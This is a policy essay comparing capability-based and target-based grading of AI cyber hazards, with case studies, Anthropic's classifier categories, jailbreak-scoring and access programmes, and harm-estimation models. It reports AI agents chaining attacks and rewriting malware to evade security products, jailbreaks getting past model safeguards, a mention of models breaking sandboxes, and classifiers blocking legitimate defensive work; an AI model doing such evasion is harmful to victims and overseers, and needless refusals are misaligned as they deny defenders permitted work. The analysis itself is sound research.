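### A very hard attack on a phone

FORCEDENTRY, an exploit from the spyware maker NSO Group, worked through Apple's iMessage and was "zero-click", meaning the victim didn't have to open or tap anything. Beer and Groß (2021), of Google's Project Zero security team, judged it "one of the most technically sophisticated exploits" they had seen. The research group Citizen Lab had found it being used against a Saudi activist.

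A model that could produce such exploits by itself would probably meet Meta's threshold for zero-days in popular software, which refers to flaws that would take human expert teams a month or more to find. Spyware can put an activist in serious danger, but the attack still gets a low grade by target because no public service depended on that phone.

Another NSO zero-day reached about 1,400 WhatsApp users. SecurityWeek reports that a US jury awarded a little over $444,000 in compensatory damages and $167 million in punitive damages. The compensation was for WhatsApp, so it does not measure the harm to users. Both sums would still fall below a billion-dollar threshold.

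A good reason to still give these exploits a high grade is that they don't stay with their first owner. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) follows a kit of 23 iPhone exploits through three users in 2025. A surveillance company's customer first used it on carefully chosen people. A suspected Russian espionage group then used it against Ukrainians who visited compromised websites, and finally a criminal group operating from China used it in broad campaigns. Google doesn't know how the kit passed between them but suspects an active market in second-hand zero-days.

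The kit took rare skill to build but much less to use. A model that can write such exploits could therefore supply many people who could never have written one, and the first victim would be a poor guide to who is attacked later. The kit doesn't work on the latest version of Apple's software, which limits the damage as people update.

### Harm that spread past its target

NotPetya is hard to grade by target because the attackers got into one company and damaged thousands of others. According to the court summary in New Jersey Courts' *Merck & Co., Inc., et al. vs. ACE*, an insurance case, someone broke into the Ukrainian company that made an accounting program called M.E. Doc. In June 2017 the program delivered malware to the company's customers, including the drug maker Merck.

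The malware infected 10,000 machines at Merck in 90 seconds and 20,000 in five minutes, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Merck Cyberattack Damages Don't Fall Within Policy Exclusion for 'Hostile/Warlike Action'* (2023). It eventually infected over 40,000 machines there and reached at least 64 countries. The shipping company Maersk spent about $300 million on its recovery, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Cyber Week in Review* (2018). CyberScoop's *US charges Russian GRU officers for NotPetya, other major hacks* cites estimates that the attack cost up to $10 billion worldwide. The White House's *Statement from the Press Secretary* blamed the Russian military and called the attack "reckless and indiscriminate".

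Hospitals were among the victims. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged*, prosecutors allege that Heritage Valley, a Pennsylvania health system with two hospitals, lost critical systems for about a week, including those for cardiology, radiology and surgery. They allege that it also lost its administrative computers for almost a month.

Someone grading by target the day before the attack would have given the accounting program a low or middling grade. A week later, the same person would have been grading an attack on hospitals and a global shipping line. The capability grade is mixed too. Breaking into a software supplier and using its product to deliver malware takes planning and skill, but the Microsoft flaw that helped the malware spread was already public because tools from the US National Security Agency had leaked.

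Most of the damage came from how fast and how far the malware travelled, and neither grading measures that directly.

The same indictment covers the attacks on Ukraine's power grid in 2015 and 2016, which used specialised malware and caused blackouts. Those attacks deserve a high grade by either method. But the attack that the White House called the costliest in history began with accounting software.

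### The same flaw in a hospital and a café

A model's skills are hard to sort by target because the skills used to break into a system often work on many kinds of target. Suppose that a model finds a critical flaw in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. A hospital's appointment page and a café's booking page may both run on PHP, so the flaw is a possible way into both. No developer could train the model to find the flaw in the café's page but not in the hospital's.

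Target-specific skill becomes more important later in an attack, such as when an intruder must work out which valve to close. A developer could try to restrict that knowledge separately. That restriction would have made no difference at Colonial or Change, where encrypting ordinary computers was enough to cause the disruption.

### Attacks that AI carried out

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to run cyberattacks. Jackson and colleagues write that AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical operations, including finding flaws, moving through networks and extracting data. They list government agencies and technology companies among the targets. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, add that the group compromised critical infrastructure in several countries.

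The group's individual techniques were ordinary. Guru and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, counted 30 of them from a standard catalogue of attackers' methods, and several accounts that they rated low-risk had used more. The group also relied on open-source tools. It stood out because it built software around the model that let Claude link the stages of an attack and choose the next step itself.

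The capability grade for this campaign therefore depends on what the evaluator tests. A benchmark of single exploits might place it in the middle, while a cyber range such as The Last Ones, where the model must complete a chain of steps, would place it much higher. The target grade is high either way, although the known harm is stolen information and not a failed service.

CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* describes a second espionage campaign with important targets. The operator, whose activity fitted Russian state espionage, hit more than 20 government and defence organisations across Ukraine and Europe. When security products flagged the operator's malware, AI agents rewrote it to get past them. That is harder than logging in with a stolen password, so the capability grade is medium to high. The known harm is again stolen information,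 including more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency.

Other cases from the same period suggest that an attack's difficulty is becoming a weaker sign of the attacker's skill. CyberScoop also describes an operation, partly run by Chinese undergraduates, that used Claude to produce more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. Anthropic concluded that an attack's sophistication no longer reliably indicates who is responsible. If that is right, developers can't assume that hard attacks will remain confined to a few careful governments with limited lists of targets.

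| Case | Hardest known step | Measured effect | Capability grade | Target grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ukraine's grid, 2015–16** | Specialised malware | Blackouts | High | High |
| **NotPetya, 2017** | Tampering with a supplier's software | Up to $10 billion; hospital systems down for a week | Medium to high | Low to medium at entry, high after the spread |
| **Colonial Pipeline, 2021** | Login with a stolen password | Pipeline shut for five days | Low | High |
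| **FORCEDENTRY, 2021** | Zero-click phone exploit | Activist targeted | High | Low |
| **Aliquippa and other utilities, 2023** | Login with a default password | Defaced screens | Low | High |
| **Change Healthcare, 2024** | Movement through the network | Claims disrupted nationwide; $3.09 billion | Low at entry, medium afterwards | High |
| **Espionage campaign, 2025** | Linking a whole attack with little human help | Stolen data | Medium to high | High |
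| **Russian-aligned espionage, reported in 2026** | Rebuilding malware to evade detection | Stolen data | Medium to high | High |

Six of the eight cases get a high target grade from the start, but their effects range from a defaced screen to billions of dollars in damage. A target's importance is better understood as an upper limit on an attack's damage than as a prediction of it. The capability grades predict damage no better, since two attacks that began with a stolen password did far more economic harm than the exploit that impressed Project Zero.

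### How often is the way in easy?

Eight well-known cases can show that the two grades sometimes differ, but not that they usually do. Writers looking for examples will first find memorable attacks, such as one that stops a pipeline with a single password. A fair estimate would require the entry method for a large, representative set of attacks on critical services, which victims often can't provide. Blount didn't know how the password had leaked, and CISA could say only that default passwords were the "likely" way into the water utilities.

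Guru and colleagues did a more systematic analysis, and Verizon used some of the results in its 2026 breach report. They studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Each account received a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the attacker's profile, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential impact.

Guru and colleagues separated technical sophistication from the rest of the score and found a correlation of only 0.28 between the two. Squaring that gives about 0.08, so sophistication accounts for roughly 8% of the variation in the rest of the score. The number of techniques an attacker used predicted the rest about as weakly.

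The tasks attackers gave Claude were more informative. Only 54 of the 832 used it for lateral movement, or going from one computer to others inside a network. Those 54 averaged 56.4 points, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. Capability tests may therefore be more useful if they measure work inside a network rather than the difficulty of getting in.

These figures cover only the accounts of people whom Anthropic caught, and only those with enough detail for the researchers to analyse. The scores measure how worrying the misuse was, not how much damage followed. They also don't isolate the target's criticality, so a weak correlation with overall risk doesn't necessarily mean a weak correlation with criticality.

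Organisations have to report large breaches of US health data whether or not the breaches are interesting. The *Annual Report to Congress on Breaches of Unsecured Protected Health Information*, from the US health department (HHS), counts 663 breaches in 2024 that each affected at least 500 people. Together they affected about 243 million people, and one hacking incident accounted for about 192 million of those, or 79%. That matches the total for Change Healthcare in TechTarget's *Change Healthcare data breach victim count rises to 193 million*. The other 662 breaches affected an average of about 77,000 people each.

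So one attack with an easy entry exposed the data of almost four times as many people as all the others combined. Change's position in the health system explains that better than the attackers' skill does. The totals don't show how many people went without treatment, though, or how the other intruders got in.

After the water attacks, CISA urged operators to use multi-factor authentication, choose strong passwords and check for default ones. This also suggests that such weaknesses are common, since agencies would otherwise have little reason to send such basic advice to whole industries. But the advice doesn't measure how common they are, and the share of attacks on critical services that are technically easy remains uncertain.

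### Are weak defences the model's problem?

A developer could reply that a water company's default password is a defect no AI model created. Changing the password costs almost nothing, while restricting a model inconveniences every honest user. CISA puts the ultimate responsibility on device manufacturers, and the maker of the controllers attacked in 2023 soon released an update that forces customers to change the default password. On this view, developers should worry about the attacks that good security can't stop.

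The reply is right about the cheapest remedy, but it is less convincing as an account of hazard, because real systems still have unpatched portals and forgotten remote-access profiles. A model that lets attackers exploit more of them adds harm, even though each attack was already possible.

Suppose 2,000 small utilities each have a slightly different weakness. A criminal gang can attack 20 of them a year and succeeds half the time, so it has ten victims. With a model, the gang can attack 1,000 a year but succeeds only a quarter of the time, so it has 250 victims. The number of victims rises 25-fold, even though each attack is half as likely to succeed as when the gang worked without the model.

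Something like this has started to happen. Jackson and colleagues describe a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI coding agent in early 2025 to extort 17 organisations in a month. The agent scanned thousands of remote-access systems, broke into networks and wrote ransom notes demanding up to $500,000. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) told Congress that relatively unsophisticated criminals are now making money this way and by selling AI-written ransomware.

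The multiplication has limits. If thousands of controllers share one default password, a simple script can try them all, and a model adds very little. A model adds more when attackers have to adapt to each network, as they did at Change in the nine days between entry and ransomware. There can also be fewer easy targets if operators fix their systems after the first wave of attacks, though small utilities with few staff will probably be the slowest to do so.

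## Which way of grading deals better with dual use?

The small utilities that are slowest to fix their systems could gain a lot from a model that finds the weaknesses for them. Capability-based grading can hinder them, because a safeguard triggered by skill at finding flaws also restricts the people who fix those flaws. Target-based grading avoids this problem for a few acts, such as sabotaging a water plant, which defenders almost never need to do. For most security work, though, it still restricts defenders, specifically those who protect the most important systems.

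### The objection

A hospital security team that wants to know whether its remote login software is safe has to search it for flaws, just as a criminal would. If the team finds one, it may write an exploit to prove the flaw is real and to check that the fix works. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that the skill of finding flaws helps both attackers and defenders. OpenAI wrote in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) that no system can be guaranteed to prevent all misuse without "severely impacting defensive uses".

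Restricting the skill could leave defenders worse off. A hospital will usually follow a developer's rules, while a criminal can turn to other models and ordinary hacking tools. Edgard Capdevielle, who runs the industrial security company Nozomi Networks, told SC Media that restricting advanced AI creates "a massive imbalance" for this reason. Delay also matters because, as AI Village, a group that runs public tests of AI safeguards, points out in *On Fable and Export Controls*, attackers exploit flaws ever sooner after someone reports them. Many open-source developers rely on AI coding agents to keep up.

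The objection is strongest for finding flaws and weaker for the later steps of an attack. The hospital's team has little reason to write ransomware or secretly copy patient records out of the hospital, though professionals who imitate attackers do sometimes rehearse these steps.

### What happened to the Wassenaar controls

Governments faced the same problem in 2013. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a voluntary agreement, then among 41 countries, to coordinate export controls on weapons and on goods with both civilian and military uses. As Hinck (2018) recounts in *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*, the Arab Spring had revealed that repressive governments were using Western software to spy on dissidents. Britain and France negotiated controls on tools connected with "intrusion software", defined as software that evades monitoring or defeats protective measures, and then extracts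 data or makes a program run someone else's instructions.

The members required export licences for products that operate or communicate with intrusion software, and for technology used to develop it, but not for the software itself. Although the concern was about who would be spied on, the text described what the code did. AI developers have done much the same, since they worry about attacks on hospitals and power grids but define their thresholds by a model's skill.

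Security companies objected when the US Commerce Department tried to implement the controls. Symantec and FireEye said the definition covered ordinary protective software, which also must alter how other programs run. Researchers would have needed licences to share proof-of-concept exploits, which show that a flaw is real. The department said potentially any exploit sent abroad, or even to a foreign national, would need one.

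Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who joined the later negotiations as a technical expert, wrote in The Hill's *Serious progress made on the Wassenaar Arrangement for global cybersecurity* that paperwork under the 2013 text could have delayed the response to the WannaCry worm by days or weeks. The department withdrew its proposal after receiving many critical comments.

The members agreed on three main changes in December 2017:

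- The software control now covers products designed for "command and control" of intrusion software, instead of anything designed to operate or communicate with it.
- Software that installs updates authorised by a system's owner is exempt.
- The technology controls no longer apply to vulnerability disclosure or cyber incident response.

The members left the broad definition of intrusion software in place. Hinck thought it was unclear how much the changes would protect legitimate tools that serve neither exempt purpose. Tools for penetration testing, in which specialists try to break into a system with its owner's permission, seem to be an example. The United States later wrote its own rule, and the Commerce Department's *EAR ‘cyber rule’ FAQs* (2022) still addressed how it applied to disclosure and incident response.

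The technology exemption depends on purpose. A researcher doesn't need a licence to send an exploit to a software maker so that the maker can fix the flaw, but may need one to sell the same exploit to a surveillance company. An export official can ask what a shipment is for and check the answer, whereas an AI model can usually judge purpose only from the user's request.

### The export controls of June 2026

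The argument returned with AI models, and Moussouris was again among the critics, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). On June 12, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

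The government acted after Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws despite its safeguards, and in one case to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested, including the small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit. Anthropic had a strong interest in finding this, though the security leaders who wrote to the government also argued that other leading models had the same problem.

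Nearly 150 of them signed the letter. Its organiser, the former Facebook security chief Alex Stamos, told Axios that the government had set a precedent that American models "can't do defensive security research" (*Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026). The government lifted the controls on June 30.

Not every use of a model's dangerous skills is dangerous. If Anthropic's tests are right, the controls kept defenders from using two powerful models for more than two weeks because of an output that attackers could have obtained elsewhere.

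### Can targets separate attack from defence?

Restricting work on critical targets would affect far fewer defenders than restricting advanced capabilities. Suppose 1,000 people test systems for a living and 20 of them test water plants. A restriction on advanced exploit-writing affects all 1,000, while a restriction on attacking industrial controllers affects only the 20. But a town with vulnerable pumps needs those 20 most.

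Even sabotage has some defensive uses. PNNL's researchers, for example, emulated attacks on their model water plant. A plant's owner may want to know whether an intruder could overfill a tank, and the most convincing way to find out is to try it on a test system. The type of target is the same as in a crime, so only permission and the absence of real damage separate the two.

A model also has trouble telling whose system it is working on. It may see a network address, a login page and a user who claims to work for the water company, but the address doesn't prove the claim. Earlier in an attack there may be no particular target. The attacker may be looking for a PHP flaw that a hospital's website shares with a café's, and a developer that restricted only work on hospital systems would let most searches for such a flaw through.

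### Anthropic's four categories

Anthropic published its most detailed attempt to draw these lines when it redeployed Fable 5. It trains its classifiers to sort cyber work into four categories. The table groups the entries by whether they depend on the target, the difficulty of the task, or neither.

| Category | Intended treatment | Depends on target | Depends on difficulty | Depends on neither (examples) |
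|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prohibited** | Block all | Sabotage of power, water, oil and gas, transport or medical devices; attacks on the internet's backbone | None | Ransomware, malware, hiding from security software |
| **High-risk dual use** | Block, until Anthropic can better limit access to known good actors | Security assessments of industrial systems, core telecom networks and financial infrastructure | Finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find | Penetration testing, writing exploits, moving through a network |
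| **Low-risk dual use** | Allow many, but still block a large fraction | None | Finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Scanning public systems, testing encryption protocols |
| **Benign** | Allow | None | Fixing simple or already identified flaws | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs |

Of the 35 entries in the four categories, only five name a type of target and three refer to how hard a flaw is to find or fix. The other 27 describe activities. Anthropic says the prohibited activities all offer far more to attackers than to defenders. Sorting cyber work by whom it benefits more is a third method, and it addresses dual use more directly than sorting by target or difficulty.

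The target alone doesn't determine which category applies, because industrial systems appear in two of them. Sabotaging a pump is prohibited, while assessing the security of its controller is high-risk dual use.

Naming industrial systems may not change the category very often. Penetration testing is already high-risk on any system, and ransomware is prohibited against any target. Naming them probably matters most for less intrusive work. For instance, scanning publicly accessible systems is normally low-risk, but a scan done as part of an assessment of a water company's controllers might count as high-risk.

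Difficulty can change an activity's risk category. Finding a flaw is low-risk if other models can do it and high-risk if they can't. Anthropic blocks automatic exploit generation in either case.

The boundaries between categories are debatable. Anthropic admits that defenders regularly use some of the techniques it prohibits, such as evading security software, but it prohibits them anyway because they are so harmful and so common in real attacks. It may also move entries between categories as it learns more.

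### What the blocking costs

Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones would get through. It calls these blocked requests a "safety margin" and made the margin much larger than for earlier models. After the dispute in June, it added another classifier, which it said would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

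When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it reported that its safeguards interrupted fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure covers all users and topics, including biology. Most people who use a general model aren't doing security work, so the share of security sessions interrupted could be far higher. A blocked request goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so the user usually still gets some kind of answer.

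In October, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) said that the safeguards on its general models "block most cyber work". A help page from the same month, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, warned that they might interrupt malware analysis, even though the published categories list reverse engineering malware as benign. The safeguards can therefore block defenders from doing work that the developer meant to allow.

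The next release suggests that much of the blocking was unnecessary. In early tests, Fable 5.2 blocked about 60% fewer cyber requests than Fable 5.1, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026). Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. If that is true, and if users made similar requests to both models, more than half of the earlier blocks added little protection. A hospital's security team would want to know what share of legitimate security requests the classifiers block, but none of these figures measures that.

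### Uplift as a partial answer

Anthropic's rule on finding flaws depends on uplift, so it tries to block Fable only from finding flaws that other models would miss. If many available models can find a flaw, blocking Fable from finding it hinders defenders and does almost nothing to stop attackers.

The same reasoning underlies its draft scale for grading jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get around its safeguards. The scale runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the last. Anthropic adds up scores on four axes:

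- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- **Breadth:** how many different offensive tasks it works for
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could obtain it

A jailbreak that scores zero on capability gain gets an overall grade of 0, however broad or easy to use it is. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in a widely used logging program that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw that month, when no other tool could, would get a higher grade. If a jailbroken model found the same flaw today, the grade would be 0, because the flaw is well known and every scanner detects it. The model's output is the same in both cases, but it would have given an attacker something new only in 2021.

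None of the four axes measures the kind of target. Breadth includes the number of targets a technique works on, but not whether anyone depends on them. A jailbreak that helped only with attacks on water plants would score lower on breadth than one that helped with attacks on many kinds of shops.

Reviewers can raise a grade above the calculated level, and one of Anthropic's suggested reasons is a new critical flaw in widely deployed software. That reason refers to how widely the software is used, as Meta's threshold does, but not to how critical the affected systems are. Anthropic mentions power grids and banks only in its earlier description of how it would respond to the worst jailbreaks, where its example was a jailbreak that someone was already using to devastate such systems.

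Uplift deals well with the Amazon case. If weaker models can produce the same output, the capability gain is close to zero and there is little reason to take the model away from defenders. Uplift deals less well with the hardest flaws, where a new model is most useful to both attackers and defenders. Pogorelec reports that an unnamed security firm tested Mythos 5.2 and found that every other frontier model it tried had missed one in six of the confirmed bugs. An uplift rule blocks the general version of the model from finding those bugs, which defenders have no other way to find.

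The rule is also hard to apply when a request arrives. Nobody knows how difficult a flaw is to find until someone has found it, so a classifier has to estimate the difficulty from the kind of search the user wants.

### Grading the model and choosing its users

A model can receive a high hazard grade without every defender losing access to it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) again describes the latest Fable and Mythos as one underlying model, so they deserve the same grade, although only vetted users get direct access to Mythos. Much of the dual-use objection is about who may use which skills, which is decided after grading.

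The current version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* offers three levels of access:

| Level | Work it allows | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Defense** | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| **Red Team** | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
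| **Specialized** | Authorised testing of critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques | Organisations | 25 | None |

The lower two levels depend on the task, while the top one depends largely on the target. Anthropic's examples of such targets are flight operating systems, power grids and the systems that transfer money between banks. Applicants must show that they are authorised to test such systems, and Anthropic reviews each applicant together with the US government. Physical-world damage and extortion stay forbidden at every level.

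Targets are more useful here than in a classifier because a human reviewer can check them. A model can't verify that a user works for the grid operator, but a reviewer can look up the company in a registry and ask who approved the test. The review also takes place before the work starts, so there is time for these checks.

A target's importance can also be a reason to give its defenders more help. In April 2026, Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gives selected defenders its strongest models. The project started with about 50 organisations, and CyberScoop's *Anthropic expanding access to Project Glasswing* reports that Anthropic then added roughly 150 more in 15 countries, across critical infrastructure sectors. In October, the company started a separate programme that sends engineers to defenders of power, water and transport systems.

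OpenAI runs a similar scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* reports that the company was expanding it to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. They can use a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses fewer legitimate security requests and can analyse programs without their source code.

Checking users takes time and leaves some people out. To qualify without the standard credentials, a small testing firm needs at least two certified testers, a business registration at least a year old, and a recent report or client reference. Anthropic is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, and it also considers whether a government might force an organisation to hand over its access.

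The security requirements create a more awkward problem, because they may exclude some of the badly defended utilities that need the most help. Even the lowest level requires an organisation to use multi-factor authentication, which must resist phishing from December 15, 2026. The requirement is sensible, because without it a criminal who stole a login could use the model too.

Anthropic partly avoids this problem by letting its business customers use Mythos 5.2 without joining the verification programme if they use it inside Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws and tracks the fixes. Here the limits come more from the product than from checks on the user.

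### Do the programmes work?

The programmes have found many flaws. By June, Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 flaws rated high or critical, according to Tolomia (2026) in *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners*. By October, the project had found more than 129,000 verified flaws of all kinds, according to 三村 (2026) in *Anthropic、Cyber Verification Programを拡張*, an article on a Japanese security site.

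A discovered software flaw still endangers a hospital until the maker fixes it and the hospital installs the fix. When Anthropic (2026) launched its infrastructure programme, it conceded that Glasswing had not yet achieved "a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". No one seems to have published a comparison of break-ins at organisations with and without access, or a count of how often approved users have misused that access.

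The most encouraging evidence comes from Firefox. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, which makes the browser, told Anthropic that each round of work with a new Claude model had left "fewer, subtler bugs to find". But he also said that Mythos 5.2 had roughly doubled the previous version's discovery figures, so the earlier rounds had evidently missed many bugs. Unlike a small water company, Mozilla also has skilled engineers who can fix what the model finds.

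### What open weights take away

All of these programmes depend on the developer controlling who can use the model. Once a company publishes a model's weights, as Moonshot AI did with Kimi K3, anyone can run a copy without applying. Capdevielle advises assuming that adversaries already have frontier models or earlier ones that are nearly as good.

If that is right, vetting users of closed models inconveniences defenders and does little to stop attackers. The best reply is that vetting still gives defenders a head start. While the strongest closed models remain ahead of the open ones, vetted defenders can find and fix flaws that nobody else can find yet, so an open model that later reaches the same level will find fewer. How much this helps depends on how quickly people install the fixes, and controllers at small utilities may go unpatched for years.

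The uplift rule also implies that restrictions should loosen as open models improve. Once a downloadable model can find a given kind of flaw, a developer that still blocks its own model from finding it mostly hinders defenders.

A company that plans to publish a model's weights has to decide before release whether the model is safe in anyone's hands, because it can't vet the people who download it or see which systems they attack. Naming critical targets therefore won't help the company much.

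## Can capability and target be combined in one estimate of harm?

In principle, one estimate can combine capability and target, because capability mainly affects the chance that an attack succeeds and the target mainly affects the damage. But the published estimates are too rough to support a threshold in dollars. Their totals also depend mostly on how much ordinary cybercrime AI adds, which neither way of grading measures.

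### Attempts, success and damage

Anterola and colleagues divide cyberattacks into types, such as phishing or ransomware against large companies. For each type they estimate a year's expected harm as

H = N × P × h

where *N* is the number of attempts, *P* is the chance that an attempt succeeds and *h* is the average harm per success. They do this once with AI and once without, and subtract:

added harm = (N × P × h with AI) − (N × P × h without AI)

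The total is the sum over all types of attack. This method avoids risk creep because it always compares against a world without AI.

Suppose AI raises an attack's chance of success from 5% to 20%, and attackers make 1,000 attempts a year on small firms and ten on a utility.

| | Small firms | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| **Attempts** | 1,000 | 10 |
| **Harm per success** | $2 million | $200 million |
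| **Expected successes without AI** | 50 | 0.5 |
| **Expected successes with AI** | 200 | 2 |
| **Harm without AI** | $100 million | $100 million |
| **Harm with AI** | $400 million | $400 million |
| **Added harm** | $300 million | $300 million |

In the equation, capability affects the chance of success and the target affects the harm per success. Grading by target alone would rank the utility far above the firms. The equation ranks them equally only because the firms face a hundred times as many attempts. If the utility faced 100 attempts, the added harm there would be $3 billion.

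In this equation, expected harm can also change when attackers switch targets but their skill stays the same. If the chance of success stayed at 5% but attackers moved ten of their 1,000 attempts from small firms to utilities, expected harm would rise by $99 million.

### Multiplying along the chain

An attack usually fails if any of its essential steps fails. Anterola and colleagues therefore multiply the chances of the steps, where each chance assumes that the earlier steps worked. Their illustration for taking over a large company's network puts getting in at 60%, running code at 50%, gaining higher privileges at 70%, moving to other computers at 65%, collecting data at 90%, copying it out at 85% and completing the attack at 80%:

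0.60 × 0.50 × 0.70 × 0.65 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 ≈ 0.084

About one attempt in 12 succeeds. If AI made the weakest step, running code, certain to work, the chance of success would double to about 17%. If AI perfected the other six steps instead, the attack would succeed half the time.

Alternative routes combine differently, because an attacker needs only one of them to work. If phishing works 30% of the time and exploiting a software flaw works 40% of the time, and the two are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.7 × 0.6), or 58%.

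The target also affects the chance of success, not just the harm per success. An attacker who wants to stop a utility's pumps must know how to operate them, which adds a step to the chain. If that step works one time in ten, the overall chance falls from 8.4% to 0.84%. A well-defended target lowers the chances of several steps at once.

### From $500 billion to $67.9 billion

The baseline comes from *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026), which estimates that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The figure includes direct losses, the cost of responding to attacks and spending on defence, but leaves out stolen intellectual property and damaged reputations. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to $16.6 billion, which Anterola and colleagues treat as a lower bound.

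They split the $500 billion among ten types of attack, then estimated what a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add if its developer gave the public access to it. The table shows five of the ten types.

| Type of attack | Attempts a year without AI | Harm per success | Harm without AI | Added harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Phishing and account takeover** | 80 million | $10,000 | $80 billion | $19.2 billion |
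| **Ransomware against small firms** | 500,000 | $550,000 | $55 billion | $8.25 billion |
| **Ransomware against large companies** | 50,000 | $4 million | $100 billion | $12 billion |
| **Zero-day chains against hardened organisations** | 2,500 | $50 million | $25 billion | $0.06 billion |
| **Disruption of critical infrastructure** | 60 | $3 billion | $18 billion | $0.01 billion |
| **All ten types** | – | – | **$500 billion** | **$67.9 billion** |

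The total also depends on who can use the model. Anterola and colleagues multiply the added harm by an exposure figure, which they set at 1 for public access through the developer's servers. They set it at 2 for open weights, because people who download a model can remove its safeguards and build it into their own tools. That would double the added harm to $135.8 billion. Safety filters on a public model would reduce the added harm to $39.3 billion, and limiting access to vetted users would reduce it to $0.32 billion.

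To keep the added harm below $1 billion, a developer would have to limit exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access (1 ÷ 67.9). The limit would be about 7% if the true baseline were $100 billion, and 0.7% if it were $1 trillion.

Estimated exposure under vetting is 0.001 for the least skilled criminals, who would rarely pass an identity check, and 0.09 for state-level attackers, who can pose as legitimate customers. Vetting is therefore least effective against the groups most able to attack a power grid. Anterola and colleagues have no measurements to support the exposure figures, and they describe the 1.5% as a target for auditors to check. An auditor would need to know, for example, how often impostors pass the identity checks and criminals take over approved accounts.

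### What drives the total

Most of the other inputs are also the researchers' own estimates, offered to illustrate the method. They chose the values for the ten types of attack to make the harms total $500 billion, so raising one value means lowering another or giving up that total.

The infrastructure row shows how much depends on these choices. Each successful attempt does $3 billion of damage, yet AI adds only about $7 million of damage a year. Anterola and colleagues assume that AI leads to 2% more attempts, or about one extra a year, and that these extra attempts succeed only 0.2% of the time, because most newcomers whom AI attracts to such difficult targets will fail.

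That may be right about newcomers, but the calculation leaves experienced attackers' odds unchanged on the 60 attempts they already make. If AI doubled their success rate from 10% to 20%, six more attacks would succeed each year, adding $18 billion in harm. The $67.9 billion figure excludes this effect, although the small-firm and utility example depends entirely on it. If existing attackers had the same improved odds as the extra ones, the added harm from ransomware against large companies would rise from $12 billion to $32 billion.

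Anterola and colleagues also hold the harm per success fixed. Their main calculation assumes that AI can't help an intruder make an outage last longer or find the one computer whose failure would close a hospital. Together these assumptions mean the target has almost no effect on the added harm.

Measured capability also affects the estimate less than one might expect. For the two types of attack on large companies, the calculation uses Mythos Preview's 60% success rate on The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network. A model that never completed that network would still add $49.9 billion in harm, so the added harm from public access to either model would far exceed the $1 billion benchmark. The 60% is doubtful, since the chain of steps gives 8.4% for the same quantity. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge this sevenfold gap but do not resolve it. With the lower figure, those two types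 of attack would add about $2.5 billion in harm instead of $18 billion.

Simple, high-volume crime makes up 73% of the total. Defenders may be able to prevent much of it with their own AI, but the calculation doesn't include any effect from defensive AI. If defensive AI prevented half of the added harm from simple crime, the total would fall to $43.1 billion.

Another problem is that the $1 billion benchmark is SB 53's limit for a single incident, whereas the $67.9 billion is a year's total, made up largely of thefts and frauds far below $1 billion. A model could exceed the benchmark many times over without causing an incident that would count under the law.

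### Bayesian networks

Jackson and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, propose using a Bayesian network to combine the evidence more flexibly. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each node stands for something uncertain, such as an attacker's skill. An arrow from one node to another means that the first affects the probabilities of the second. When new evidence changes one node, the software recalculates the rest.

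In the network, a model's test results inform a node for its skill, reports on criminal groups inform a node for the attacker, and surveys of security practices inform a node for the victim. If a new model does better on exploit-writing, an evaluator updates only the skill node. After a break-in, an investigator can also use the network to work backwards and estimate which cause was most likely.

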